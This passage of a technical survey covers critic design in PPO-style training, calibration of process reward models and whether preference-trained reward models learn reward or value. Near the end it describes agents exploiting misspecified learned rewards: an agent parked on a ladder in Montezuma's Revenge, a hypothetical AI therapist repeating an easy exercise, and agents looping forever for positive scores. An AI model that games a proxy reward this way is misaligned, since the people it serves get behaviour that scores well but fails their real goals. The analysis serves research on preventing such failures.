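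Taking logarithms turns the multiplications into additions. TPPO's critic outputs one number per token, sums the numbers up to the current position, and passes the total through the logistic function σ:

V̂(sₜ) = σ(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₜ)

Here c₁ sets the starting log-odds and each later c is a change to them. Training still compares every V̂(sₜ) with the final outcome, now using cross-entropy loss. Each cᵢ affects every prediction from position i onward, so for T tokens its gradient is the sum of V̂(sₜ) − R from position i to the end, divided by T. Neighbouring changes therefore get different training signals even though all the labels are the same. However, nothing forces the learned numbers to equal the true likelihood ratios.

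When Wang and colleagues trained critics for the same fixed policy, the gain in direction accuracy was small:

| Critic | All nonzero changes | Changes above one standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, squared error | 50.51% | 51.19% |
| Standard, cross-entropy | 50.70% | 51.14% |
| TPPO, cross-entropy | 52.71% | 53.94% |

TPPO's improvement of two or three percentage points in direction accuracy still leaves the critic wrong almost half the time, yet the method raised average maths scores by 7.0 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 8.4 points for an 8-billion-parameter one. Small improvements may build up over many updates, and the gap in direction accuracy widened to between 3.9 and 6.8 points in full training runs. TPPO's predictions were also closer to the estimated values at every position tested, so getting the overall level of the values right may matter as much as tracking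 how they change.

Wang and colleagues also report that the sign of the advantage agreed with their reference 15 to 20 points more often. This is weaker evidence of good tracking than it seems, because when the reward is 0 or 1 and the prediction lies strictly between them, R − V̂ is positive for correct answers and negative for wrong ones, however inaccurate the prediction is. TPPO's logistic function keeps predictions in that range, whereas a standard critic can go outside it. Bounded predictions alone do not explain the higher scores, though, because a standard critic with a logistic output and cross-entropy loss improved on PPO by less than TPPO did.

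The score gains also depend on the baseline. These are average accuracies in percent on each paper's seven maths tests, which largely overlap:

| Experiment | PPO | GRPO | Modified critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | 37.6 | 39.3 | 45.6 |
| Wang and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | 34.6 | 35.4 | 41.6 |
| Li and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | 48.5 | 47.9 | 50.5 |
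| Wang and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | 37.5 | 38.5 | 45.9 |

Both teams started from the same base models but used different training problems. For the larger model, Li and colleagues' ordinary PPO scored higher than Wang and colleagues' improved version. The modified critic did better in every comparison within a single experiment, but a team with a stronger baseline might gain only a couple of points from it.

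### More samples or less bootstrapping

VinePPO removes the learned critic and estimates the value of intermediate points in an answer by sampling. According to Yang and colleagues, it restarts the language model from such a point, generates several continuations and averages their rewards. These are still Monte Carlo estimates, so they are unbiased, but each point now has its own outcomes instead of a label it shares with the whole answer.

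Estimating values from sampled continuations requires generating a lot of text. When the value is near 0.5, estimating the change across one step with a standard error of 0.05 takes 200 continuations from each side of the step. An answer with ten steps needs roughly 2,000 continuations. Policy training can tolerate noisier estimates because it averages over many answers, but every extra continuation still takes time to generate, especially when answers are long.

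VC-PPO keeps the critic and corrects two sources of bias. Developers commonly initialise the critic from a reward model trained to score complete answers, so the critic's first estimates for partial answers can be systematically wrong. VC-PPO therefore trains the critic on outcomes from a fixed policy before policy training begins. The second bias comes from setting λ below 1. With λ = 0.95, the final reward has a weight of 0.0035% in the target for a token 200 steps earlier. The rest of the target consists of the critic's predictions, so information about the outcome takes many updates to reach the start of a long answer.

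VC-PPO trains the critic with λ = 1, which replaces bootstrapping with Monte Carlo fitting, and uses a separate, lower λ for the policy. VAPO, a later extension, also adjusts λ to the length of the answer, because a value that works for 200 tokens almost erases the final reward after 10,000.

Yang and colleagues think both methods clearly help with long reasoning. Later comparisons are less favourable. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, VAPO scored 32.0% on the smaller model, against 34.6% for ordinary PPO, and 37.6% on the larger one, against 37.5%. Because Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both kept the critic's λ at 1, their results show weaknesses of outcome fitting in language models but don't show that bootstrapped critics would do better.

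### Critics that reason before scoring

Some of the error may come from the critic's design rather than its labels. A standard critic reads a partial solution and outputs a number in one pass through the network. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, argue that a single pass provides too little computation for the task. Predicting success can require finding an error in a proof or working out how the rest of it might go. They cite a theoretical construction in which computing the value is as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial time. Theorists believe a fixed-depth transformer can't do this in one pass. The construction uses specially built problems, so it doesn't prove that ordinary maths solutions are this hard to judge.

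Their experiments support the argument more directly. They fitted standard critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to the outcomes of a fixed 8-billion-parameter policy, using ten random seeds for each critic size. The larger critics were hardly more accurate than the smaller ones, and results varied sharply between seeds.

Shan and colleagues then trained a generative critic, which writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the policy's size and recent average success rate. The score divided by 10 is the critic's prediction v̂, and its training reward is 1 − (R − v̂)², so it too learns from single outcomes. This critic became more accurate with size and varied less between seeds.

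On new problems from the training distribution, its mean squared error was 0.053, compared with 0.067 for the standard critic. The typical error thus fell only from about 0.26 to 0.23. The gap was wider on unfamiliar problems, with errors of 0.025 and 0.052 on a set of competition questions. The generative critic was also better at picking the best of several possible next steps:

| Candidates | Random choice | Standard critic | Generative critic |
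|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

General reasoning ability alone was not enough. OpenAI's GPT-5, given the same prompt but no training on this policy's outcomes, had a mean squared error of 0.129, more than twice that of the trained 8-billion-parameter critic. A strong model may detect a flaw in a solution but fail to predict how often a particular weaker model would recover from it.

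In policy training, the generative critic averaged 51.9% on six maths tests, against 50.4% for VC-PPO and 50.2% for GRPO. Each of its training iterations took about 2.1 times as much computation as standard PPO. The 1.5-point gain over VC-PPO may not justify the extra computation, although the generative critic's lead was still growing late in training.

### Why many systems dropped the critic

Yang and colleagues give two reasons why methods without critics became the default for language models. A critic is usually as large as the model it helps to train, so it roughly doubles the memory requirement. Developers can also estimate a problem's value by sampling several answers to it, which takes little compute and doesn't require training a second network. ReMax, an early critic-free method, matched PPO's performance while using half the GPU memory and training twice as fast.

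GRPO, the most widely used of these methods, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. That average is a Monte Carlo estimate of the value at the start of the problem. It cannot reflect anything that happens later, so every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If five of eight answers are correct, every token in a correct answer gets the same positive credit, even those in a mistake that the model later corrected.

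Whether a critic's errors can bias the policy gradient depends on λ. With λ = 1, subtracting any prediction that depends only on the text so far leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the same prediction applies to every token the model might choose next. The error still adds noise, which matters on a finite batch. With λ below 1, the advantage also includes the critic's later predictions, and their errors can bias the gradient.

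A critic is worth training only if its predictions vary within an answer. If it predicts the same value throughout, R − V̂(sₜ) is the same at every token, and PPO assigns credit as uniformly as GRPO while still training a second model.

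## How can miscalibration be measured and corrected?

If a system can be run repeatedly from the same starting point, researchers can measure an evaluator's calibration by comparing its predictions with how often the runs succeed. Bellman calibration, a weaker check that needs only single steps, compares predictions with bootstrapped targets averaged over states with the same score. Repeated runs show that process reward models often overestimate a language model's chance of success. A correction fitted to one language model's continuations can be wrong for another's.

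### Measuring calibration with repeated runs

Suppose a process reward model scores 100 partial solutions, and many restarts from each one reveal the true chances of success:

| Number of partial solutions | Score | True chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 30 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 40 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts cases into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with its average outcome. Here, solutions scored at 0.9 succeed 60% of the time and those scored at 0.3 succeed 20% of the time. Weighting the two gaps by each bin's share of the cases gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.22.

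The Brier score is the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome. With the true chances used as outcomes, the score here is 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.5² + 0.4 × 0.1² = 0.082. Changing every prediction of 0.9 to 0.6 and every 0.3 to 0.2 would reduce the ECE to zero but leave a Brier score of 0.024, because the evaluator would still give the same prediction for solutions with a true chance of 0.8 and those with a true chance of 0.4. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) therefore compares evaluators by Brier score and log loss, which both improve when a calibrated evaluator separates good cases from bad ones.

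Brier scores are comparable only if the labels are equally noisy. In the example, labels based on eight continuations each would raise the expected Brier score from 0.082 to 0.105, and single outcomes would raise it to 0.266. Averaging within bins removes much of this noise from the ECE unless the bins are small. With 25 single outcomes in a bin and a true chance of 0.5, even a perfect evaluator shows an average gap of about 0.08.

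With enough observed outcomes, the simplest correction is to map each score to a new value. Platt scaling replaces a raw score r with σ(ar + b), fitting a and b to the outcomes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* shows why a reward model trained on preferences needs this step. Passing one such model's raw scores through σ gave predictions of 0.90 where the true success rate was 0.47. For a different judge, which outputs probabilities directly, recalibrating with 100 labels reduced the ECE on individual reasoning steps from 0.073 to 0.011. Parameters fitted only on maths problems also worked for that judge in the other domains tested, except code.

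### Bellman calibration

Van der Laan and Kallus developed Bellman calibration for settings where long-run outcomes are unavailable. It groups states by their predicted value and requires each group's average bootstrapped target to equal that prediction:

V̂(s) = E[r + γV̂(s′) | V̂(s)]

The Bellman equation requires the expected residual to be zero at every state, whereas Bellman calibration requires only that the residuals average to zero among states with the same score. A Bellman-calibrated evaluator may therefore not satisfy the Bellman equation at every state.

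Grouping also makes the error easier to estimate from samples. To estimate the square of a group's average residual, one can multiply a transition's TD error by the average TD error of other transitions with similar scores. The noise in the two factors is independent, so this method doesn't require a second sample of the next state.

In the earlier three-state chain, an evaluator that predicts 0.9 everywhere has residuals of 0, 0 and 0.3. All three states have the same score and their average residual is 0.1, so the evaluator fails the test, but it passes if the data omit the final transition.

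An evaluator can be Bellman calibrated and still be inaccurate, even with complete on-policy data. Suppose half of all runs pass through two states and always succeed, while the other half pass through one state and always fail. With γ = 1, predicting 0.5 everywhere gives residuals of 0 and −0.5 along the successful run and 0.5 along the failed one. These average to zero, so the evaluator is Bellman calibrated. But two thirds of the states visited lead to success, so it is not calibrated against outcomes. The first state's residual is zero because its target is the evaluator's own prediction of 0.5 for the next state, not the final outcome of 1.

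Van der Laan and Kallus's bound on value error, described earlier in words, has this form for γ below 1:

RMS value error ≤ √C/(1 − γ) × (calibration error + refinement error)

The calibration error is the root mean square of the groups' average residuals, and the refinement error is the error that would remain after the best possible relabelling of the scores. With γ = 0.99 and C = 1, the bound for a Bellman-calibrated evaluator with a refinement error of 0.02 allows a value error of up to 2. This is uninformative if the value is a probability, because two probabilities can differ by at most 1.

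The coefficient C measures how well the data cover the states reached by a hypothetical process. The process starts from a random state in the data and, before each step of the policy, swaps the current state for a random recorded state with the same score. If the policy's steps keep the distribution of states the same as in the data, C is 1. C grows if the process reaches some states much more often than they appear in the data, and is infinite if it reaches states with no weight in the data. If C rises from 1 to 4, the bound doubles.

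### Correcting scores from single steps

Van der Laan and Kallus also give a method for correcting a trained evaluator, called iterated Bellman calibration. The version that uses fixed bins works as follows:

1. Freeze the original evaluator and sort the recorded states into bins by its scores.
2. For each transition, compute the reward plus the discounted current prediction for the next state.
3. Replace each bin's prediction with the average of its targets.
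4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the predictions settle.

The evaluator predicts 0.9 throughout the three-state chain, so all the states fall in one bin. Their targets are 0.9, 0.9 and, on average, 0.6, so the prediction falls to their mean, 0.8. The next round uses targets of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, which average 0.73. Each round removes a third of the remaining error, and after nine rounds the prediction is within 0.01 of the true value, 0.6.

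If the data come from a policy other than the one being evaluated, the targets must be corrected for the difference in how the two policies choose actions. Van der Laan and Kallus combine importance weights with a learned prediction of each target. The combined target is right on average if either the weights or the learned predictions are correct. When the policy that collected the data rarely takes the evaluated policy's actions, the weights become large and the targets unstable. Calibrating the values of state-action pairs avoids the weights, but the guarantee holds only for the distribution of recorded pairs.

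More bins preserve more of the original evaluator's distinctions but leave fewer transitions in each. The analysis suggests a number of bins close to the cube root of the number of transitions, or about 20 for 8,000 transitions. Isotonic regression instead chooses the bins automatically by requiring that corrected predictions never fall as the original score rises. But the bins can then change from round to round, so the proof about value error no longer applies. Van der Laan and Kallus recommend choosing the bins with one isotonic fit and then keeping them fixed.

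The method is guaranteed to reduce calibration error given enough data, accurate target corrections and enough rounds, but the guarantee for value error is much weaker. Even with unlimited data, the bound allows the corrected predictions to have up to √C/(1 − γ) times the value error of the original predictions.

In simulations, the correction helped most when the scores were informative but on the wrong scale. The correction reduced the mean squared value error by about 22% when fitted Q-evaluation had stopped after only four rounds. When the rewards had changed since training, a correction fitted to 100 recent transitions reduced this error by 37%.

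The results were less encouraging on Hopper, a simulated robot. For a network trained with 1,000 updates, the recommended method reduced the Bellman calibration error by a little over a fifth, but the error in the estimated values of whole policies fell by only 2%, and the mean squared Bellman error hardly changed. Simpler corrections, including a straight-line rescaling, could increase the calibration error.

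### How process reward models get their labels

Language models can generate the outcomes that Bellman calibration doesn't use. To label a partial solution, developers sample N continuations and count how many (K) reach the right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to turn this count into a label. A soft label is the fraction K/N, and a hard label is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds.

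A hard label records whether at least one of the sampled continuations succeeds, so an evaluator trained on hard labels can overestimate the chance that a single continuation succeeds. If that chance is 0.2, at least one of eight continuations will succeed 83% of the time. An evaluator that fits the hard labels perfectly would output 0.83, about four times the chance of success on one attempt.

Soft labels are right on average but noisy. Most pipelines use a fixed number of continuations, whereas *From Static to Dynamic* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses between 6 and 32, with more when the estimate is uncertain. Six continuations give a standard error of about 0.09 when the true chance of success is 0.95, but matching that takes 32 when the chance is 0.5. Stopping early is risky because a partial solution with a 0.2 chance of success fails six times in a row 26% of the time, and its label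 could then be 0.

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* addresses the noise in the training loss. Its model, BetaPRM, predicts a probability distribution over the chance of success, with mean μ and concentration κ, and is trained to maximise the probability of the observed number of successes. The distribution's standard deviation is √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)). For a mean of 0.7, this is 0.26 when κ = 2 and 0.06 when κ = 50, so two steps can have the same score but differ in how reliable that score is.

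Sampling more continuations cannot fix errors that come from the model writing them. *SCAN* (2025) attributes most wrong step labels to that model's limitations. The model may fail after a correct step, or reach the right answer after a wrong step by correcting the mistake. Xie and colleagues found that hard labels from seven models agreed with human judgements of each step only 61% to 67% of the time. Agreement rose to at most 71% when another language model discounted successes that depended on a later correction.

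Successes that follow a wrong step count as errors in the label if the score is meant to find mistakes, because a wrong step should then get a low label even if the model usually recovers. If the score is meant to predict success, the label should include those recoveries, since removing them makes the forecast too low.

### How much process reward models overestimate

In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a leading small open process reward model, on solutions by six language models. They wrote eight solutions to each problem and sampled eight continuations after every step. The table shows the ECE for four of the models, before and after correction, on a standard set of maths problems (MATH500) and on harder ones from the American competition AIME:

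| Model writing the solutions | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.07 |

The errors before correction were mostly overestimates. For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, predictions that were too high accounted for 97% of the Brier score.

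Park and colleagues corrected the scores with quantile regression, using continuations from 500 other maths problems. The corrected model predicts three levels, which the true chance should fall below in 10%, 50% and 90% of similar cases respectively. For the 10% level, the loss penalizes an overestimate nine times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size, which pushes the prediction down. The corrected figures in the table use the 50% level.

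This correction adjusts some of the reward model's weights, so it can lower one score of 0.9 more than another, depending on the problem and the solution so far. Standard methods such as isotonic regression and histogram binning use only the score, and they often failed on AIME. But a small ECE on AIME can be easy to get. Llama-3.2-1B solved only 0.4% of the problems, so always predicting almost zero would be nearly enough to get a small ECE for that model.

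According to *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026), quantile regression has two weaknesses. The quantile levels must be chosen before training, and the predictions can cross, so that the predicted 40% quantile falls below the 30% one. The paper's method learns the whole quantile curve at once, using a form of optimal transport that prevents crossing. On AIME, it cut expected calibration error by an average of 52%, compared with 25% for quantile regression.

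Ma and colleagues' version of quantile regression trains only an output layer, whereas Park and colleagues' version also changes the network's internal weights. For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, Ma and colleagues report a fall from 0.77 to 0.42 with optimal transport, while Park and colleagues report a fall from 0.51 to 0.07 with quantile regression. The starting figures differ even though both teams tested the same reward model, so these results do not settle which method is better. The optimal-transport method depends on the original scores being informative. With the reward model ReasonEval-7B and solutions by Qwen2.5-7B, it worsened the Brier score on MATH500 from 0.14 to 0.22.

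### Using calibrated scores to allocate compute

For a 99% chance of at least one right answer, the earlier formula for the number of attempts becomes log(0.01)/log(1 − p). Even an accurate average for p can give too few. Suppose three problems look alike to the reward model but have success chances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Their average of 0.5 calls for seven attempts, which give the hardest problem only a 79% chance of at least one right answer. An estimate of 0.2 calls for 21. Park and colleagues therefore use the 10% level to set the number of attempts, up to a maximum of 64. The original reward model then chooses among the answers. Accuracies on MATH500 are in percent:

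| Model | One answer | 64 answers | Adaptive, original scores | Adaptive, corrected scores | Share of 64 used with corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6 | 47.6 | 22.8 | 46.2 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6 | 64.4 | 46.7 | 62.2 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.9 | 85.4 | 79.9 | 83.7 | 23% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6 | 86.4 | 75.7 | 85.7 | 31% |

The original scores were so high that the formula almost always set the number of answers to one, which removed the benefit of sampling. With the corrected scores, the formula used far fewer answers than the fixed budget, and accuracy stayed within about two points of the fixed budget's. The savings were small on AIME, where the formula still used 91% to 100% of the maximum number of answers.

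The 99% target is the chance that at least one answer is right. Actual accuracy is much lower because the reward model still has to pick that answer, and some problems need more than 64 attempts.

BetaPRM's reliability estimates can be used to decide when to stop sampling answers. After each batch, sampling stops if the leading answer's pessimistic score exceeds every other answer's optimistic score. Otherwise, the language model restarts from a weak or uncertain step in a competing answer. Compared with always generating 16 answers, this method used up to 33.57% fewer tokens and improved accuracy.

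### Whose outcomes count

Before a solution begins, the reward model's only input is the problem, so it gives the same score whichever language model will attempt it. On MATH500, the six models' accuracy with one answer per problem ranged from 23% to 80%, so no single score for a problem can be calibrated for all of them.

In October 2026, *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* named the two sources of error in the identity described earlier. PRM uncertainty is the reward model's error in estimating the success rate of the language model that generated its training labels, and policy uncertainty is the error that comes from switching to another language model. If the reward model gives a score of 0.85 when the labelling model succeeds 80% of the time and the current model succeeds 50% of the time, PRM uncertainty is 0.05 and policy uncertainty is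 0.30. More labels from the labelling model could remove only the 0.05 of PRM uncertainty.

The experiments tested for each source of error in turn. The reward model's errors centred on zero for held-out problems of a familiar type and were larger for a type left out of training. When a weaker language model wrote the continuations, the scores were too high on average even for familiar problems. The overestimate was larger on unfamiliar problems, but those results mix the two sources of error.

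The proposed remedy, BayesianPRM, trains 20 predictors on top of one network. A second network learns how much weight to give each predictor for each partial solution, and a final step shifts weight towards the lower predictions. With the published settings, predictions of 0.6 and 0.8 that the second network weights equally combine to about 0.604 instead of their average, 0.7. Across four benchmarks, BayesianPRM reduced the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.257 to 0.186.

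That final step uses no information about the model that will continue the solution. If all 20 predictors had correctly learned a strong model's 90% success rate, they would all output 0.9, and the reweighting would change nothing, however weak the current model was. Correcting the estimates for a particular model requires data on that model's own successes and failures. Park and colleagues' procedure takes about 640,000 continuations for 500 problems if each solution has 20 steps, and a model still in training would soon need a new set of continuations.

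### When only the ranking matters

Choosing among finished answers requires only the right ranking, so a miscalibrated reward model can still choose well. Good calibration also does not guarantee a good choice. For MATH500 solutions by Qwen2.5-7B, Ma and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.10 for ReasonEval-7B and 0.17 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Yet in Park and colleagues' experiments, choosing among 64 answers with ReasonEval lowered accuracy from 79.9% to 75.0%, while the worse-calibrated Qwen reward model raised it to 85.4%.

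When a method averages the scores of several steps, as BetaPRM and BayesianPRM do, miscalibration can change the ranking of solutions even if the individual steps are ranked correctly. Suppose one solution has step scores of 0.9 and 0.2, and another has 0.6 and 0.6. The second has the higher average, 0.60 against 0.55. If the true chances are the squares of these scores, the averages become 0.425 for the first solution and 0.36 for the second, so the first ranks higher.

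## Do reward models learn reward, or value?

A reward model trained on human comparisons learns to predict which option people prefer. People often prefer a situation because of what they expect to follow from it, so the fitted scores can be closer to values than to rewards. A system trained to maximize the sum of these scores counts the same future repeatedly, and may get the highest total by waiting just short of the goal. Making a reward model's scores consistent within an answer makes its early scores better predictors of its final score, but doesn't test whether the final score is right.

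### Fitting scores to comparisons

For each prompt x, training minimises the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability that the answer the rater preferred beats the one the rater rejected:

L = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

If the two answers have equal scores, the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores 2 higher, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it scores 2 lower, the loss rises to 2.13.

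When many raters judge the same pair, the loss is smallest when the predicted probability equals the share of raters who prefer the first answer. If that share is 90%, the best gap between the two scores is log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. The gap therefore measures how reliably raters choose one answer over the other, which can differ from how much better that answer is. A spelling mistake that everyone notices can produce a larger gap than a serious error that half the raters miss.

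Most pairs have only one label, and the loss on a single label keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that training could, in principle, push these gaps towards infinity. In practice, they stay finite because a neural network gives similar answers similar scores. In tests on synthetic data, ordinary Bradley-Terry models learned something about the true strength of preferences, but *ResponseRank* describes this information as indirect and potentially unreliable.

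### What the comparisons leave open

*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) defines identifiability relative to a graph in which each comparison joins two items, because only differences between scores matter. If the graph is connected, one extra condition, such as requiring the scores to sum to zero, determines every score.

For a language model, raters normally compare answers to the same prompt. The comparison graph then splits into at least one piece per prompt, and each piece has its own arbitrary constant. The network's shared weights produce some constant for each prompt, but the comparisons don't determine it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives this as the reason a single score needs recalibration before it can serve as a measure of confidence.

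The loss also contains no later state or observed return, so it does not require the scores to satisfy a Bellman equation or match average outcomes.

It is unclear whether the true outcome is the rater's judgement or what happens later. If it is the rater's judgement, a calibrated model would give a probability of 73% to choices that new raters make 73% of the time. But a rater may prefer one diet plan to another today, when whether the plan works becomes clear only after months, and that result never enters the training data.

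The two can differ systematically. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers raters who give an answer limited attention and otherwise fall back on default tastes, such as a liking for familiar formats or concise answers. Suppose the merits a rater notices favour a thorough answer by 0.5, while default tastes favour a concise one by 0.8. The concise answer wins 57% of the time, and a reward model can fit this perfectly by wrongly scoring the concise answer 0.3 higher.

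Other patterns don't fit any set of scores. If raters prefer A to B and B to C, each 73% of the time, scores that match both rates also predict that raters prefer A to C 88% of the time. If raters split evenly between A and C, any set of scores must get at least one of the three pairs wrong.

Pooling raters hides further differences. If 60% of raters always prefer A and 40% always prefer B, the fitted reward gap is 0.41, the same as if every rater chose A 60% of the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* concludes that pooled comparisons don't recover a neutral human preference. The score depends partly on how the developers sampled and combined the judgements.

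### The reward implied by a value function

Even a perfectly consistent evaluator can be evaluating the wrong thing. Take any function v of the state and a fixed policy, and define its implied reward as

r_v(s) = v(s) − γE[v(s′) | s]

Moving the last term to the other side gives v(s) = r_v(s) + γE[v(s′) | s], which is the Bellman equation with r_v as the reward. So v is exactly the policy's value function for that reward if γ is below 1, or if every run ends and v is zero after the end.

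Comparing this definition with that of the Bellman residual gives

ε(s) = r_v(s) − E[r | s]

The residual is the implied reward minus the real expected reward. In the earlier three-state chain, the flat evaluator's predictions of 0.9 imply rewards of 0, 0 and 0.9, whereas the real average rewards are 0, 0 and 0.6. Those predictions would be exactly right for a task whose final reward averaged 0.9. Comparing the implied rewards with recorded rewards reveals the difference. If the reward is itself a learned score, a residual of zero shows only that the two learned functions are consistent with each other.

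In an extreme case, the reward for each transition taken is v(s) − γv(s′). The discounted rewards along any run then add up to v(s₀), because every later term cancels. The evaluator is therefore exactly right for every policy, but the reward gives no reason to choose one policy over another.

Potential-based shaping uses the same cancellation. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that a designer can add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the real reward, where the potential Φ is any function of the state. If Φ is zero at the end of a run, the discounted additions sum to −Φ(s₀). The agent's actions can't change that total, so the best policy stays the same, but the agent gets earlier feedback on its progress.

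If the agent instead receives a reward of Φ(s) for every step it spends in state s, these rewards don't cancel, so it can keep collecting them by staying where the potential is high.

### When people judge by what they expect to happen

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how ordinary reward learning can produce such rewards. They start with a woman who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, in which case eating them has a low reward but a high value.

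In their model, a person scores a short piece of behaviour by its bootstrapped return, the sum of the rewards in it plus the value of the state where it ends. The standard method assumes that only the rewards matter. Suppose the person compares two moves from the same state, one leading to s₁ and the other to s₁′. The reward in the shared starting state cancels, so the person chooses the first with probability σ(V(s₁) − V(s₁′)). The reward model gives this choice probability σ(r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₁′)).

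With unlimited data, r̂ therefore equals V plus a constant across the states that the comparisons connect. The method has recovered the person's values, but the training algorithm then uses them as rewards. Comparisons of longer pieces of behaviour produce a mixture of reward and value.

A three-state example illustrates this. An agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. Each attempt to leave has a small probability ε of taking it to an intermediate state with a reward of −1. There it can stay or move to the goal, which gives a large reward M and always sends it back to the common state. The aim is to maximise the average reward per step.

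With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, the best policy is always to try to move. It completes a cycle in 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. Suppose a proxy reward is correct except in the intermediate state, where it gives M/20, or 5. Under the proxy, the full cycle earns 1.03 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. An agent that maximises the proxy will therefore stay there and earn a true reward of −1 per step, the worst average any policy can get.

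The third row below uses the optimal values as the reward, shifted so that the common state gets 0:

| Reward used | Common state | Intermediate state | Goal | Average if always moving | Average if staying in the intermediate state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 100 | 0.97 | −1 |
| Proxy | 0 | 5 | 100 | 1.03 | 5 |
| Optimal value | 0 | 97.1 | 99.0 | 1.92 | 97.1 |

The intermediate state is worth almost as much as the goal because it leads straight there, so mixing a little value into the reward is enough to change the best policy. With these numbers, staying becomes the better choice when the reward is just over 2% value and the rest is true reward. With the M/20 proxy, the agent gets stuck whenever ε is below 1/19, regardless of the size of M.

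Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions behind the failure. The agent can't return often to the states with high reward, and it can easily remain in states that have high value but low reward. They cite an experiment by Borja Ibarz and colleagues (2018) on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player must use a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward favoured the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there indefinitely.

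They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. The therapist first asks patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer periods. If the learned reward is high for each short success and stops once the patient is cured, the therapist may keep repeating the first exercise.

The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues don't expect real reward models to be exact blends of reward and value. This failure is a greater risk when an agent receives a learned score after every step than when a reward model scores a finished answer once, because a single final score leaves the agent no intermediate score to collect repeatedly.

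### Mistaking advantage for reward

The answer depends heavily on which forward-looking quantity people's choices reflect. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, assume that people judge behaviour by regret, meaning how much return it gives up compared with acting optimally. Suppose each step earns a reward of −1, and two walkers each take two steps, one towards a goal and the other directly away from it. Both have earned −2, but the first has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4, because the second walker must also retrace two steps. Most people would presumably prefer the first walk.

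If choices follow regret, the standard method learns the optimal advantage, which compares an action's value with that of the best action in the same state:

A*(s, a) = E[r + γV*(s′) | s, a] − V*(s)

The optimal advantage is the true reward plus a shaping term whose potential is V*, so maximising it leaves the best policy unchanged. Knox and colleagues also argue directly that no policy can do better than always taking the best action, because in every state the best action has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative one.

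In the three-state example, an agent rewarded with values would stay in the intermediate state, whereas one rewarded with advantages would leave at once. After adjusting for the use of average reward, moving from that state has an advantage of 0, and staying has an advantage of −1.97.

Learned advantages are less safe than exact ones, because the comparisons don't fix their zero point. When both pieces of behaviour have the same length, adding 0.1 to every step's score doesn't change the predicted preferences. But it can change the best policy if the agent can choose how long a task lasts. If any loop has a positive total score, the agent can collect more by going round it forever than by finishing. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will hurry to finish, even when it should continue.

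Knox and colleagues reduced this problem by including behaviour that continues past the end of the task, where every further step has a reward of 0. This gives the scores a reference point. In 30 randomly generated grid worlds with simulated preferences, the change significantly improved the policies at every dataset size except the smallest, 300 comparisons. But it didn't make the highest advantage exactly zero in every state, so some bias for or against finishing remained.

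When the highest learned advantage in every state is zero, treating the learned advantages as rewards does not harm the final policy. It also speeds up learning compared with the true reward, because each advantage already reflects the long-term effect of an action. But the extra reinforcement learning is unnecessary, since an agent that took the action with the highest learned advantage did better than the agents that learned from the advantages as rewards.

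Knox and colleagues use this to reinterpret the training of chat models. Developers commonly maximise the score of each response separately, as if the conversation ended there. This ignores the response's effect on later turns if the score measures only immediate reward, but it is correct if the score measures advantage, which already includes that effect.

Comparing responses to the same prompt can't distinguish an advantage from a Q-value, because the two differ by V* of the prompt, which cancels. The distinction would matter if a developer added up the scores over a conversation. Adding advantages would be safe, but adding Q-values would count later turns more than once, and the arbitrary constant for each prompt could favour longer or shorter conversations.

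### Estimating goals and expectations separately

Another remedy is to model the person's expectations explicitly. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, fit two functions to the comparisons, a reward r and a value V. They score each piece of behaviour by its bootstrapped return:

score = r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + V(s_T)

The difference between two scores then goes into the same logistic formula as before. After training, the agent keeps r as its goal and can discard V.

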